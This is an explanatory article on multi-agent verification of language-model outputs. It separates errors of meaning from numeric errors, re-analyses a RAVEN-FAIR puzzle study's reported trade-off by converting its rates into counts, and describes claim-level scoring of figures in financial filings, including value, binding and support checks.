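# Multi-agent verification in language models: effects on semantic grounding and numeric accuracy

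## How language-model agents check one another, and the two kinds of error they face

In multi-agent verification, several language-model agents check, criticise, vote on or merge one another's output before the system answers. Developers use it because a language model writes false sentences as fluently as true ones, and a second copy of the model is cheaper and faster than a human reviewer. Research on the idea has grown quickly. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews 141 studies of debate, one of the main forms of multi-agent verification, of which 14 are from 2023, 57 from 2024 and 70 from 2025, although the search ended in July 2025. Most of this work uses general-knowledge questions and mathematics. In medicine, software and fraud detection, developers mainly add debate as a safety layer to catch errors.

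### Agents, traces and answers

For checking, an agent can be as little as one call to a language model, with its own instructions and its own view of the task. The common definition, according to Motger and colleagues, is stricter and requires a system that reasons, plans, remembers and uses tools to pursue a goal. In 81.5% of the debate designs in the review, all agents ran on the same underlying model, so they differed mostly in their prompts and the randomness of text generation.

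An agent usually writes both a reasoning trace, or rationale, which sets out the facts it invokes and the steps it takes, and a final answer, which is what the user asked for. Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, point out that most evaluations score only the final answer, although a system can pick the right option for reasons that the source does not support, and a doctor acts on the reasons too. The distinction also affects what agents can check. In the debate prompts that Tran and Kiela (2026) used in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, each debater has to think in private and output only its answer, so the critic never sees the reasoning behind it.

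### Two errors in one sentence

For example, an agent might have to state in one sentence how a retailer's revenue changed and why. The retailer reports revenue of $200 million for 2024 and $230 million for 2025, and attributes the growth to twelve new stores. A good answer would be "Revenue rose 15% because the company opened stores." A bad answer would be "Revenue rose 13% as shoppers moved online."

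Suppose a company's revenue rose 15% in 2025 because it opened stores, but an agent writes, "Revenue rose 13% as shoppers moved online." The invented move online is a failure of semantic grounding, the degree to which the source or the world supports the facts, rules and relations in an answer. A fact, rule or relation without such support is a hallucination. The 13% is a failure of numeric accuracy, the degree to which the figures in an answer have the right value and refer to what the answer claims they refer to. The agent divided the $30 million increase by revenue in 2025 instead of 2024. Either error can occur alone, since an answer can give the right cause with the wrong number ("Revenue rose 13% because the company opened stores") or the right number with an invented cause ("Revenue rose 15% as shoppers moved online").

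Numeric errors come in two forms. A value error is a mistake in copying, reading or calculating a figure. A binding error attaches a correct figure to the wrong entity, concept, period, unit or scope. In a test in *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026), for example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reported that the Point72 investment group held 256 shares in a games company. That was the holding of one member firm, and the whole group held 2,854,645.

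Researchers define "hallucination" differently, which matters when comparing their rates. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, use an older division into intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the input, and extrinsic ones, which external evidence does not support. Jang and colleagues separate claims that a reference can refute from claims that no reference can settle, such as the statistic that a finding occurs in "roughly 12% of such presentations". Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, also apply the word to dollar amounts and percentages that they deliberately altered. A fall in a published hallucination rate may therefore concern facts, figures or both, so readers need to check what each paper counted.

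### One task, six arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the agents do not communicate. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled many answers to the same question from one model, 40 in their main experiments, and took the most frequent answer. Each sample contains a reasoning path and an answer, but the vote counts only the answers. For arithmetic, a small program extracts the first number after the words "The answer is". If five agents attempt the retailer task, they might vote three to two for 15%, but the vote would not establish the cause, since the three agents in the majority may have given three different reasons. Wang and colleagues note that the method needs a fixed set of possible answers, and that extending it to free text would require a good measure of whether two texts agree.

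In a panel, an agent reads the other agents' answers instead of counting votes. Jang and colleagues built a panel of three agents, prompted to act as a diagnostician, a pharmacist and a general fact-checker, which answer in parallel. A moderator then writes the final answer from their responses, the original question and any source document, and is instructed to keep only conclusions that at least two of the three independently support. The moderator is an aggregator, meaning the agent or rule that produces the final answer from the other agents' outputs. In a simple vote, the aggregator is the counting rule. On the retailer task, a moderator like this would drop the move online if only one agent had mentioned it. By the same rule, it would drop the correct 15% if the other two agents had divided by the wrong year, unless it went back to the revenue figures itself.

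Aggregators can have fewer options than that. The judge in Tran and Kiela's debate prompts receives two candidate answers and, if both are wrong, must pick the one closer to correct. It cannot abstain, which means declining to accept or reject a claim because the evidence is insufficient.

In debate, agents read one another's answers before giving their final ones. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) describes a two-round version. In the first round, the agents answer independently. In the second, each agent receives the text of all the other agents' first answers and may revise its own. A plurality vote over the revised answers then decides the result. Because the agents, sampling settings and final vote are the same as in the no-communication condition, any difference in the result comes from the exchange. On the retailer task, the agent with 13% might see a peer's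 15%, redo the division and correct itself. But an agent with the right cause might also see two peers mention online shopping and add it to its own sentence.

Motger and colleagues use the word "debate" only for discussions in which two or more agents work on the same task and can make opposing arguments over multiple rounds. This definition excludes an agent reflecting on its own draft, one-way feedback, and agents that each do a separate part of a job. Many products sold as teams of agents would not meet it.

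In a cascade, agents work in sequence on one text. In Jamshidi and colleagues' formulation, agent *i* receives the original prompt *p* and all earlier responses, and produces an updated response, *o*ᵢ = *M*ᵢ(*p* ⊕ *o*₁ ⊕ … ⊕ *o*ᵢ₋₁), where *M*ᵢ is the agent's model and ⊕ concatenates texts. The last response is the output. Suppose the first agent writes the bad sentence about the retailer. The second may delete the mention of shoppers, for which it finds no evidence, and leave the 13% unchanged. The third may tidy the wording, and no agent has to judge whether the 13% is correct.

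Another arrangement divides the work among specialists, and a later agent merges their parts. One agent copies two revenue figures from the annual report, another calculates the change, and a third writes the sentence. If the first agent copies $230 million as $220 million, the second correctly calculates a change of 10% from the wrong figure, and the third reports it in a well-written sentence. Singh and Pawar describe a similar chain for company accounts, with a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer, in which each agent receives only the previous agent's text. In their example, the researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst uses that figure to calculate a year-on-year increase of 8.3%, the writer adds an explanation about supply chains, and the reviewer approves the result as well-structured and soundly reasoned. The text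 was internally consistent, which was all the reviewer could check without source documents.

The remaining arrangement separates writing from checking. In *Multi-Agent Verification* (Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du, 2025), one model generates a number of candidate answers, 16 in the main comparison. Several other agents each check one aspect of every candidate, such as the mathematics or the logic, and return only true or false. The system selects the candidate that the most checkers approve. In the retailer example, one checker could test the division and another could compare the stated cause with the annual report.

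In an example from Lifshitz and colleagues, five checkers examined an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem. Three found the mistake. Of the two that approved the solution, one gave an immediate verdict without working through the steps, and the other had instructions to check unit conversions, though the problem had no units to convert. An approval therefore means little until one knows what the checker was asked to do. The system also selects the candidate with the highest score, even if that score is low, so it always returns one, even when every candidate is wrong.

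Only this last arrangement is verification in the strict sense, where an agent tests a finished claim against something and returns a verdict without rewriting it. Voting compares answers that no agent has examined. Panels and debates mix examination with revision, so a claim can be dropped without any agent finding it false, or kept because none challenged it. A cascade consists entirely of revision. Where specialists divide the work, an agent called a reviewer is not verifying if it has nothing to compare the text with. Strict checkers are rare in the debate literature. Motger and colleagues found an explicit verifier role in 6.0% of the 151 designs they coded, compared with 38.4% that had a judge to make the final decision.

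### Where the hope came from

Debate began as a proposal for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested training two agents on a zero-sum game in which they argue over a question and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving et al. treated as an empirical question.

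In one example, an agent states how many primes there are below some large number and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is also false, and the opponent points to that half. The agents keep halving until a single number is left. The judge, who could not have counted the primes, only has to add, subtract and check whether this number is prime. In the idealised theory, with perfect play, a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) computation can decide any question in PSPACE this way. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, though possibly only in an enormous amount of time.

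All this depends on the judge being able to settle the last step for certain. Irving and colleagues note that agents cannot usefully debate a coin flip if nobody ever reveals the coin. It also depends on who the judge is. In an experiment reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3%, based on their prior beliefs, to 57.6%. When groups of language models judged, none of the methods tried for combining their verdicts led to a significant improvement, even with more judges.

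The version most developers know came later and required neither training nor a human. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several instances of an existing model answer a question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and revise over several rounds until they reached a common answer. They presented the procedure as a remedy for both kinds of error, with gains on arithmetic and fewer false statements of fact. The intuition is that agents make different mistakes, so an answer they agree on is more likely to be right. They also warned that agents can confidently agree on a wrong answer. Others have since questioned whether the gains come from the conversation. Tran and Kiela found that single agents outperform multi-agent systems on questions that need several linked steps of reasoning when both can use the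 same amount of text to reason.

That dispute is mostly about whether debate improves final answers overall, which leaves open whether facts and figures improve together. There is some reason to doubt that they do. A cautious reviser can deal with an invented cause by deleting it, but softer wording doesn't correct a wrong percentage, so some agent has to go back to the $200 million and the $230 million and redo the division.

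## The study that reported the trade-off, and what its figures show

In November 2025, Urgun and Arı reported a "Semantic-Numeric Trade-off" in how language models solve abstract puzzles. They had four models attempt the same puzzles, first with a single call and later as a team of agents, and measured errors in meaning and errors in numbers separately. Such a trade-off would mean that a team invents fewer rules but gets more numbers wrong than a single call. The published percentages show this pattern in only one of the four models. Those percentages appear to be shares of each model's wrong answers. After they are converted into error counts, that model no longer shows the pattern, but another one does.

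### Puzzles without answer choices

The puzzles came from RAVEN-FAIR, a dataset that Benny, Pekar and Wolf (2020) introduced in *Scale-Localized Abstract Reasoning*. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of images with the last one missing. The rows follow between four and eight rules, which the solver has to use to infer the missing image. For example, the number of shapes might grow by one from one image to the next while their colour stays the same.

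The solver normally picks from eight options. Benny and colleagues made RAVEN-FAIR because the options in the older RAVEN dataset revealed the answer. Each wrong option in RAVEN differed from the right one in a single attribute, so the right answer was the option that had most in common with the others. A network that saw only the options, not the grid, got 80.17% of the answers right. For RAVEN-FAIR, they generated the wrong options differently, and in the same kind of test a network got 17.24% right, fairly close to the 12.5% expected from guessing.

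Urgun and Arı gave the models no answer options, so this repair did not affect their results, and their scores are not comparable with multiple-choice scores on the same dataset. They converted each puzzle into JSON, a text format for structured data, from which the model had to work out the missing image. A software tool then turned the model's answer into a picture for comparison with the correct one. Because the models reasoned over text, the experiment is more relevant to text tasks than "visual reasoning" suggests.

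The four models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Mini, Anthropic's Claude-3.5-Haiku, Meta's LLaMA-3.3-70B and Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash. Each attempted 1,200 puzzles in four set-ups:

- In the single-shot set-up, the model answered once.
- In the embedding-based set-up, the model answered repeatedly, and a program compared the responses as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The similarity threshold was 0.8.
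- In the self-reflection set-up, the model reviewed its own answer.
- In the multi-agent set-up, separate agents each handled one feature of the image, such as size, and a master agent combined their results.

The number of puzzles solved, out of 1,200, was as follows.

| Model | Single shot | Embedding-based | Self-reflection | Multi-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 561 | 646 | 556 | 541 |
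| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 369 | 372 | 293 | 391 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 383 | 385 | 375 | 496 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 406 | 401 | 396 | 363 |

No set-up was best for every model. Compared with a single call, the team of agents did much better with LLaMA, slightly better with Claude, and worse with the other two models. Self-reflection lowered the number of solved puzzles for all four.

These counts are safer to use than the accuracy percentages that Urgun and Arı published. They used the label "overall accuracy" throughout, but divided the correct answers by the number of usable answers for the first two set-ups and by all 1,200 puzzles for the last two. They reported that LLaMA gained 8.76 percentage points from the multi-agent set-up, but the gain is 9.4 points when both accuracies are calculated out of 1,200.

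### The reported error rates

Urgun and Arı tracked two types of error. "Semantic hallucination" means misreading the puzzle's meaning, such as by inventing a rule, and "numeric misperception" means misreading its quantities. The rates changed as follows from the single-shot to the multi-agent set-up.

| Model | Semantic hallucination | Numeric misperception |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 55.43% → 67.40% | 34.96% → 45.05% |
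| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 83.56% → 85.68% | 70.25% → 55.39% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 83.23% → 90.84% | 66.08% → 95.86% |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 76.76% → 72.68% | 55.47% → 65.76% |

Gemini was the only one of the four models in which the hallucination rate fell while numeric misperception rose. Claude showed the reverse, and both measures rose in GPT-4.1-Mini and LLaMA.

The paper's discussion does not always match these figures. Urgun and Arı write that LLaMA's results reinforce the trade-off, although both of its rates went up. A figure caption calls GPT-4.1-Mini's rise from 55.43% to 67.40% a substantial improvement, and the conclusion calls Gemini's fall from 76.76% to 72.68% a slight increase. Their general verdict is more careful. They write that multi-agent validation "alters reasoning balance rather than universally enhancing semantic precision". The term "trade-off" implies a firmer finding than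 that.

### What the percentages are shares of

LLaMA's single-shot hallucination rate of 83.23% matches 660 of the 793 puzzles it answered wrongly. It does not match any whole number of answers out of all 1,200 puzzles, or out of the 1,176 for which LLaMA gave a usable answer. The nearest possible rate in both cases is 83.25%. In the multi-agent set-up, LLaMA gave 677 wrong answers, and 615 of 677 is 90.84%, which also matches the published rate.

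The match holds for all twelve figures for GPT-4.1-Mini, Claude and LLaMA, which cover both error types in both set-ups. An arbitrary percentage with two decimals would match less than one time in ten, so twelve matches are not a coincidence. Another hint is a note to the results in which Urgun and Arı state that they calculated two other percentages, which grade the wrong answers, over incorrect answers only.

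The counts for Gemini are approximate because its four published rates narrowly fail the test. For example, 581 of its 757 wrong answers would be 76.75%, but the published rate is 76.76%.

Multiplying each rate by the number of wrong answers gives the number of answers with each type of error.

| Model | Wrong answers | With a hallucination | With a numeric error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 635 → 546 | 352 → 368 | 222 → 246 |
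| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 827 → 789 | 691 → 676 | 581 → 437 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 793 → 677 | 660 → 615 | 524 → 649 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 757 → 824 | about 581 → 599 | about 420 → 542 |

The counts and rates of numeric errors move in the same direction in all four models, but those of hallucinations move in opposite directions in three of them. LLaMA and Claude produced fewer answers with a hallucination when working as a team, although their hallucination rates rose. Gemini produced slightly more, although its rate fell.

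The hallucination rate is a share of wrong answers, so it can rise even when the number of hallucinations falls. With a team of agents, LLaMA's wrong answers fell by 14.6% and its hallucinations by only 6.8%, so hallucinations made up a larger share of its wrong answers. Gemini's wrong answers grew by 8.9% and its hallucinations by only about 3%, so their share fell. On these puzzles, LLaMA gave 45 fewer answers with a hallucination and Gemini about 18 more, but a developer who looked only at the rates would conclude that the agents made LLaMA invent more rules and Gemini fewer.

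The share of wrong answers that involve a particular fault is still useful for understanding how a system fails and deciding which faults to work on first. It cannot show whether the fault has become more or less common, which requires counting how often it occurs over a fixed set of tasks.

The trade-off appears only in LLaMA when measured by count. Claude improved on both types of error, and GPT-4.1-Mini and Gemini got worse on both. The trade-off therefore appears in one of the four models under each reading, but the model is different.

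If there is a real trade-off in this data, it is in LLaMA's results. LLaMA solved 113 more puzzles in the multi-agent set-up than in the single-shot set-up, but it also produced 125 more answers with a wrong number. The count of wrong answers with no numeric error fell from 269 to 28.

### Errors that come together

The two types of error overlap heavily. Of LLaMA's 793 wrong single-shot answers, 660 have a hallucination label and 524 have a numeric error label. That makes 1,184 labels, so at least 391 answers must have both. In the multi-agent set-up, at least 587 of the 677 wrong answers have both.

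We would expect this from puzzles of this kind. Suppose the last row shows two triangles, then three, and each image should have one more than the image before. A model that invents a different rule, in which the third image combines the first two, will draw five triangles instead of four, so one mistake produces both an invented rule and a wrong quantity. Another model might state the right rule and miscount. Both errors would receive the numeric label, but they need different repairs, since the first model calculated correctly from a false premise.

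The arithmetic suggests that Urgun and Arı labelled only wrong answers. If so, their counts also leave out errors behind correct answers, such as when a model invents a rule but happens to draw the right image. Jang and colleagues' warning that a system can be right for unsupported reasons applies here too.

### How much could be chance

If each of the 1,200 puzzles were an independent draw, the difference between two error counts would have a standard deviation of roughly 20 to 25. The changes in hallucinations for Claude (15 fewer), GPT-4.1-Mini (16 more) and Gemini (about 18 more) are all smaller than that, and LLaMA's drop of 45 is a little under two standard deviations. The changes in numeric errors for LLaMA (125 more), Gemini (about 122 more) and Claude (144 fewer) are each at least five standard deviations. GPT-4.1-Mini's 24 extra numeric errors could easily be noise.

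On this view, the result is weaker and stranger than a trade-off, because splitting the work among agents strongly affected numeric accuracy, but in different directions for different models, and had little clear effect on hallucinations, except perhaps in LLaMA.

The calculation probably overstates the noise, because the models faced the same puzzles in both set-ups and a hard puzzle tends to stay hard. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this consistency in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* by running 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, 79.7% of the problems had the same result in all five runs. For a fixed set of problems, treating every run as independent made the error margins about twice as wide as they should have been. If the same held for RAVEN-FAIR, LLaMA's drop in hallucinations would be unlikely to be noise, but the other three changes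 would still be within two standard deviations. However, results on coding problems at one sampling temperature are only a rough guide to results on puzzles.

A more serious problem is that Urgun and Arı ran each configuration five times and published the best run, which they openly describe as an estimate of the upper bound. The best of several runs depends on how much a system's scores vary as well as on how good the system is. If scores are normally distributed, the best of five is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If two systems both averaged 40%, one with a standard deviation of one point between runs and the other with three, their best runs would average about 41.2% and 43.5%, and the less reliable system would look better.

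Researchers in other areas of machine learning have reported this problem before. *Let's Play Again* (2019), a study of agents that learn to play Atari games, warns that choosing by maximum score favours models whose scores vary widely. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the effect for classifiers trained on tables of data. Reporting the best of ten random seeds raised the AUC, a score that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking, by 0.045 on average. The inflation disappeared in datasets of about 5,000 rows. Roth leaves open whether the result applies to text, so it does not justify subtracting a similar amount from the RAVEN-FAIR scores.

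Results from teams of agents may well vary more between runs than results from single calls, because each puzzle gives a team several chances to go wrong. If so, reporting only the best of five runs would inflate the multi-agent scores more than the single-call scores. Checking this would require the results of the other four runs.

Urgun and Arı present their approach as consistent with recent advice against relying on single runs, citing *Do Repetitions Matter?* (Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues, 2025), but that paper gives different advice. Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues ran eight models three times on 105 mathematics problems and compared the ranking from a single run with the ranking from all three. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the single run put at least one pair of models in the wrong order. They recommend averaging at least two runs and reporting the uncertainty, whereas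 keeping only the best run discards the information that the repetition was meant to provide.

Reporting that information would have taken little extra work, since the five runs already existed. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs are enough to estimate how much of a score's uncertainty comes from the model's randomness and how much from the choice of problems. They also found that 12 of 15 pairs of neighbouring models on their leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-Mini, so a ranking alone can mislead.

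### Puzzles without a usable answer

Coverage, the share of tasks on which a system gives a usable answer, also changed between the set-ups. GPT-4.1-Mini failed to give a usable answer to 4 puzzles with a single call and to 113 as a team, where its coverage fell to 90.6%. The team gave 89 fewer wrong answers but also 20 fewer correct ones, so the drop in wrong answers is not evidence of better reasoning. Accuracy rose from 46.9% to 49.8% among usable answers but fell from 46.8% to 45.1% across all puzzles.

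Missing answers also affect error counts, because a missing answer cannot contain a hallucination. GPT-4.1-Mini's hallucinations rose by 16 even though it gave 109 fewer usable answers. As a share of usable answers, they rose from 29.4% to 33.9%. Converting counts to shares does not alter the direction of change for any model, so the finding about LLaMA does not depend on coverage.

The starkest case is Claude under self-reflection, where coverage dropped from 99.7% to 75.2%. Claude's success rate among usable answers rose from 30.9% to 32.5%, but it solved 76 fewer puzzles. Urgun and Arı attribute the loss to refusals and overly critical self-assessment, and name coverage as a confounding factor in their comparisons. For the multi-agent set-up, they point to failed tool calls and poor coordination, including errors by the agent responsible for size. Answers missing because of such failures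 are breakdowns and should not count as abstentions.

### Gemini's figures

Gemini's published hallucination rate (83.56%) and numeric misperception rate (70.25%) in the embedding-based set-up are doubtful. They are identical to Claude's single-shot rates, and neither corresponds to a whole number of the 789 wrong answers Gemini gave in that set-up. The most likely explanation is a copying error.

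This does not prove that Gemini's multi-agent rates are wrong, but they also do not correspond to a whole number of answers. Because Gemini is the only model whose rates show the trade-off, the rate-based evidence for it comes from the least reliable figures in the study.

### Division of labour without checking

Even if its figures were perfect, the experiment would provide little evidence about verification, because no agent was asked to test another agent's claim against the puzzle. As in the arrangement of specialists described earlier, the feature agents divided the puzzle between them and the master agent combined their results.

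The study can therefore show what happens when a model solves a puzzle in pieces, but not whether a second agent catches an invented rule or misses a wrong number, because no agent had that job. Splitting the work might harm numeric accuracy because an agent that sees only sizes can't tell that they depend on the number of shapes. Urgun and Arı did not test this explanation, which would also have to account for why Claude's numeric errors fell by a quarter.

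Urgun and Arı scored the models' written explanations, and the multi-agent set-up raised the score of all four models to above 9. Gemini's score rose from 2.62 to 9.35 while it solved 43 fewer puzzles, and GPT-4.1-Mini's rose from 3.14 to 9.74 while it solved 20 fewer. A reviewer who judged these systems by their explanations would therefore have preferred the multi-agent version of every model. Urgun and Arı call the general mismatch between explanation quality and accuracy a "CoT-Accuracy Paradox", after chain of thought, the usual name for written step-by-step reasoning, and suggest that models may be justifying answers after the fact.

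### What remains of the finding

The experiment can no longer be repeated exactly because two of its models have been shut down. Google shut down Gemini-1.5-Flash on September 29, 2025, before the paper appeared, and Anthropic shut down Claude-3.5-Haiku on February 19, 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1-Mini on January 14, 2027. LLaMA-3.3-70B can still be run because its weights are public. It also shows the clearest trade-off by count, so rerunning the experiment on it and publishing all five results would be worthwhile.

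Urgun and Arı acknowledge much of this. They write that reporting only the best run rules out analyzing variance or statistical significance, and they call for averages and confidence intervals in future work. They also describe the effects as specific to each model. They consider multi-agent systems promising where semantic grounding is critical, but say that "additional coordination mechanisms are necessary" where numbers must be precise. The warning about numbers has better support than the recommendation about grounding, because numeric errors rose sharply in two models, while only LLaMA's results give even moderate evidence of fewer hallucinations.

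They propose combining the team of agents with the embedding comparison as one such mechanism. Their results give little reason to expect this to fix the numeric errors, because two answers that differ only in a digit can have almost the same embedding. With LLaMA, the comparison repeatedly accepted identical mistakes. With GPT-4.1-Mini, it led to 85 more solved puzzles, but the number of answers with a hallucination rose from 352 to 392.

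## Counting errors of meaning and errors of number separately

The RAVEN-FAIR error rates were hard to interpret because they were shares of wrong answers, and the number of wrong answers changed with every set-up. Written answers are also hard to score as a whole, because one paragraph about a company can contain ten facts and figures, some right and some wrong. An evaluation should therefore score each claim separately. The most thorough method for figures comes from NumTrace, a benchmark on company filings that Zhu and colleagues published in October 2026. It does not cover claims without numbers, which need a separate method.

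### Splitting the answer into claims

The first step is to split the answer into claims that each state one thing. If the claims are too small, figures lose their context. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that puts France's population at 64.5 million in 2026, excluding overseas departments. Splitting it as finely as possible produces the claim "France has a population of 64.5 million", which lacks the year and area, so a checker might compare it with the wrong statistic. Keeping the sentence whole avoids this, but then a wrong year makes the whole claim false, and the score does not show which part was wrong.

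Liu and colleagues' solution is to store the core fact with its qualifiers attached and to score each part. If only the year is wrong, two of the three parts are still correct. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, the resulting scores differed from human scores by about 0.08 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores from two older methods differed slightly more.

Partial credit makes less sense for figures. Someone who uses the population of the wrong year has a wrong number, even if the other qualifiers are correct. For figures, it is better to keep the qualifiers but require all of them to be correct.

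Language models usually do the splitting of answers into claims, and they do it well. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims from 15 answers by hand. Only one claim misstated the original answer, but 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. That is a small share, but a claim such as "It rose 15%" can't be checked without knowing what rose and when.

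Answers should be split into claims in the same way for every system being compared, because finer splitting produces more claims and changes the denominator. In their evaluation of *FinGround*, a system that checks answers about company filings, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used one prompt to split the output of every system they tested.

### Three verdicts for each figure

The next step is to find the figures and record what each one refers to. Zhu and colleagues did this with a pattern-matching program that linked each figure to its place in the source and to the item in the question that it answered. They described what a figure refers to along five dimensions: entity, concept, period, unit and scope (the level of aggregation, such as one firm or a whole group).

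Each figure then gets three separate verdicts:

- Value: do the digits match the source? If the agent calculated the figure, does the arithmetic follow from the inputs it used?
- Binding: does the figure refer to what the answer claims, on all five dimensions?
- Support: is the cited source authoritative and up to date, and does it back both the number and its meaning?

The Point72 error shows why one verdict is not enough. GPT-6 Astra reported 256 shares instead of the group's 2,854,645. It had copied 256 correctly from one member firm's report, so the answer passes the value check. The answer fails the binding check on entity and scope, and it fails the support check because the cited line is not about the group. A program that only looks for the number in the filing would accept the answer. Comparing the answer with the correct total would reveal the error, but not whether the agent had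 miscopied a digit or picked the wrong firm.

The agents in the benchmark made errors on the other dimensions too.

| Dimension | What the source gives | What the agent used it for |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | ExxonMobil's long-term debt due within a year, $4,892 million | All debt due within a year, which was $4,955 million |
| Period | Part of Microsoft's long-term debt, $7,832 million, from a first-quarter report | The same item at the end of fiscal 2026, which was $9,227 million |
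| Unit | $542 in a JPMorgan pay table | $0.54 million |

An agent can report the correct number but take it from the wrong document. One agent had to find a limit in Apple's filing for fiscal 2022 and copied it from the filing for fiscal 2024. The limit was 50% in both years, so comparing the answer with the reference answer would not reveal the error, but the answer fails the binding check because the period is wrong.

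Zhu and colleagues call a figure that passes the value check and fails the binding check "right number, wrong account". Its rate over *N* scored claims is

*r* = (1/*N*) Σ *V*ᵢ(1 − *B*ᵢ),

where *V*ᵢ is 1 if claim *i* passes the value check and *B*ᵢ is 1 if it passes the binding check. Otherwise each is 0. A claim adds to the sum only if its value is right and its binding is wrong.

The two pass rates alone do not determine what share of claims pass the value check but fail the binding check. Suppose that in each of two sets of 100 claims, 90 pass the value check and 90 pass the binding check. In the first set, the same 10 claims fail both checks, so the share is 0%. In the second, 10 claims fail the value check and a different 10 fail the binding check, so the share is 10%. A reviewer who compared only the digits would catch every wrong claim in the first set but only half of them in the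 second. An evaluation therefore has to record both verdicts for every claim.

Whether an error counts as one of value or binding depends partly on convention. Many people would call the retailer's 13%, which came from dividing by the wrong year's revenue, a miscalculation. Under Zhu and colleagues' rules, it passes the value check because 30 divided by 230 is 13%, but fails the binding check because it is not the growth rate. Their value check also ignores factors of a thousand, so mistaking dollars for thousands of dollars counts as a binding error.

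### Other claims, and coverage

Claims without figures must also be compared with the source. Guo and colleagues classify claims as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. If the retailer's report attributes the growth to new stores and does not mention online shopping, the claim "shoppers moved online" is unverifiable. Counting it as supported would treat missing evidence as agreement.

Whether a claim is verifiable also depends on what the search found. When Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4o their own search component, its rate of contradicted and unverifiable claims fell from 18.6% to 11.3% without any added checking. Checkers therefore have to be compared on the same evidence. The rate Guo and colleagues report also includes numerical claims, which have to be removed before errors of meaning and number can be counted separately.

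Coverage should be reported next to both error counts, because otherwise a system can get a perfect score by making one safe claim and stopping. Liu and colleagues point out that scores based only on the share of correct claims favour short answers. In NumTrace, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each declined to answer about 17 to 18% of the items in the questions, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash declined 3.3%.

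The scorer could not evaluate 36.8% of the figures Claude wrote, compared with 4.3% for GPT and 20.8% for DeepSeek, mostly because the cited passage contained no figure that the benchmark had on record. Zhu and colleagues therefore do not rank the three models.

### What the agents got wrong

The 540 questions draw on 2,163 documents filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission: 120 are about financial statements, 200 about executives' deferred pay and 220 about the shareholdings of investment managers. Each model went through the same four steps once per question: searching, extracting figures, calculating and writing a short report. No other agent checked the work, so the results show which errors a checker would face but don't measure how well checking works.

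| Model | Figures scored | Value passes | Binding passes | Support passes | Right number, wrong account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,454 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 92.4% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,347 | 98.8% | 94.7% | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1,568 | 95.2% | 84.6% | 78.1% | 14.9% |

Of the claims that failed, 82% of Claude's, 77% of GPT's and 68% of DeepSeek's had the right number but the wrong meaning. The convention about calculations accounts for some of these errors. Without the claims that failed only because a correct calculation gave something other than the reference value, the shares fall to 72%, 62% and 54%, still a majority for every model.

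Questions about group holdings were the hardest. Only 42 to 49% of the figures passed the binding check, compared with 88 to 100% for questions about one firm's position on the same form. The agents could evidently read the form, but they often gave one firm's shares as the group's total. Poor search results explain part of the problem. In a separate test with standard queries, the search found all the necessary evidence for only 57% of the questions.

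### Errors in the scorer

Zhu and colleagues examined 224 of Claude's apparent failures and found that 172 were mistakes by the first version of the scorer. For example, it misread time periods written in ordinary language and treated refusals as missing answers. Fixing these problems raised Claude's binding pass rate from 70.8% to 93.8% on the same output. An unchecked scorer could easily produce a false 23-point improvement between two designs if only one of them wrote dates in a format the scorer could read.

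A financial analyst then compared 360 scored claims with the filings. After weighting to represent all scored claims, the analyst judged about 20% of the binding failures to be correct and about 5% of the binding passes to be wrong. The value check failed few claims, but those failures were less reliable, and the analyst judged 26 of 31 to be correct. By the analyst's labels, 99.7% of figures had the right value and 88.0% had the right binding, compared with 97.8% and 90.6% by the scorer's. Correcting the scorer therefore widens the gap between value and binding accuracy. The analyst had seen labels from two language models before deciding, which may have influenced the result.

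### Why finance agents fail

A second study also found few arithmetic errors. Before designing a system to verify financial claims, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FinVerify*, sorted 190 wrong trajectories from a public dataset of finance agents by type of error. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's searches, calculations and answer. They attributed 76.3% to missing, wrong or unsupported evidence and 16.8% to a wrong definition, method or interpretation. Another 4.2% compared things that were not comparable, and 1.6% used the wrong period. Only two trajectories (1.1%) had an error in arithmetic, sign or accounting identities.

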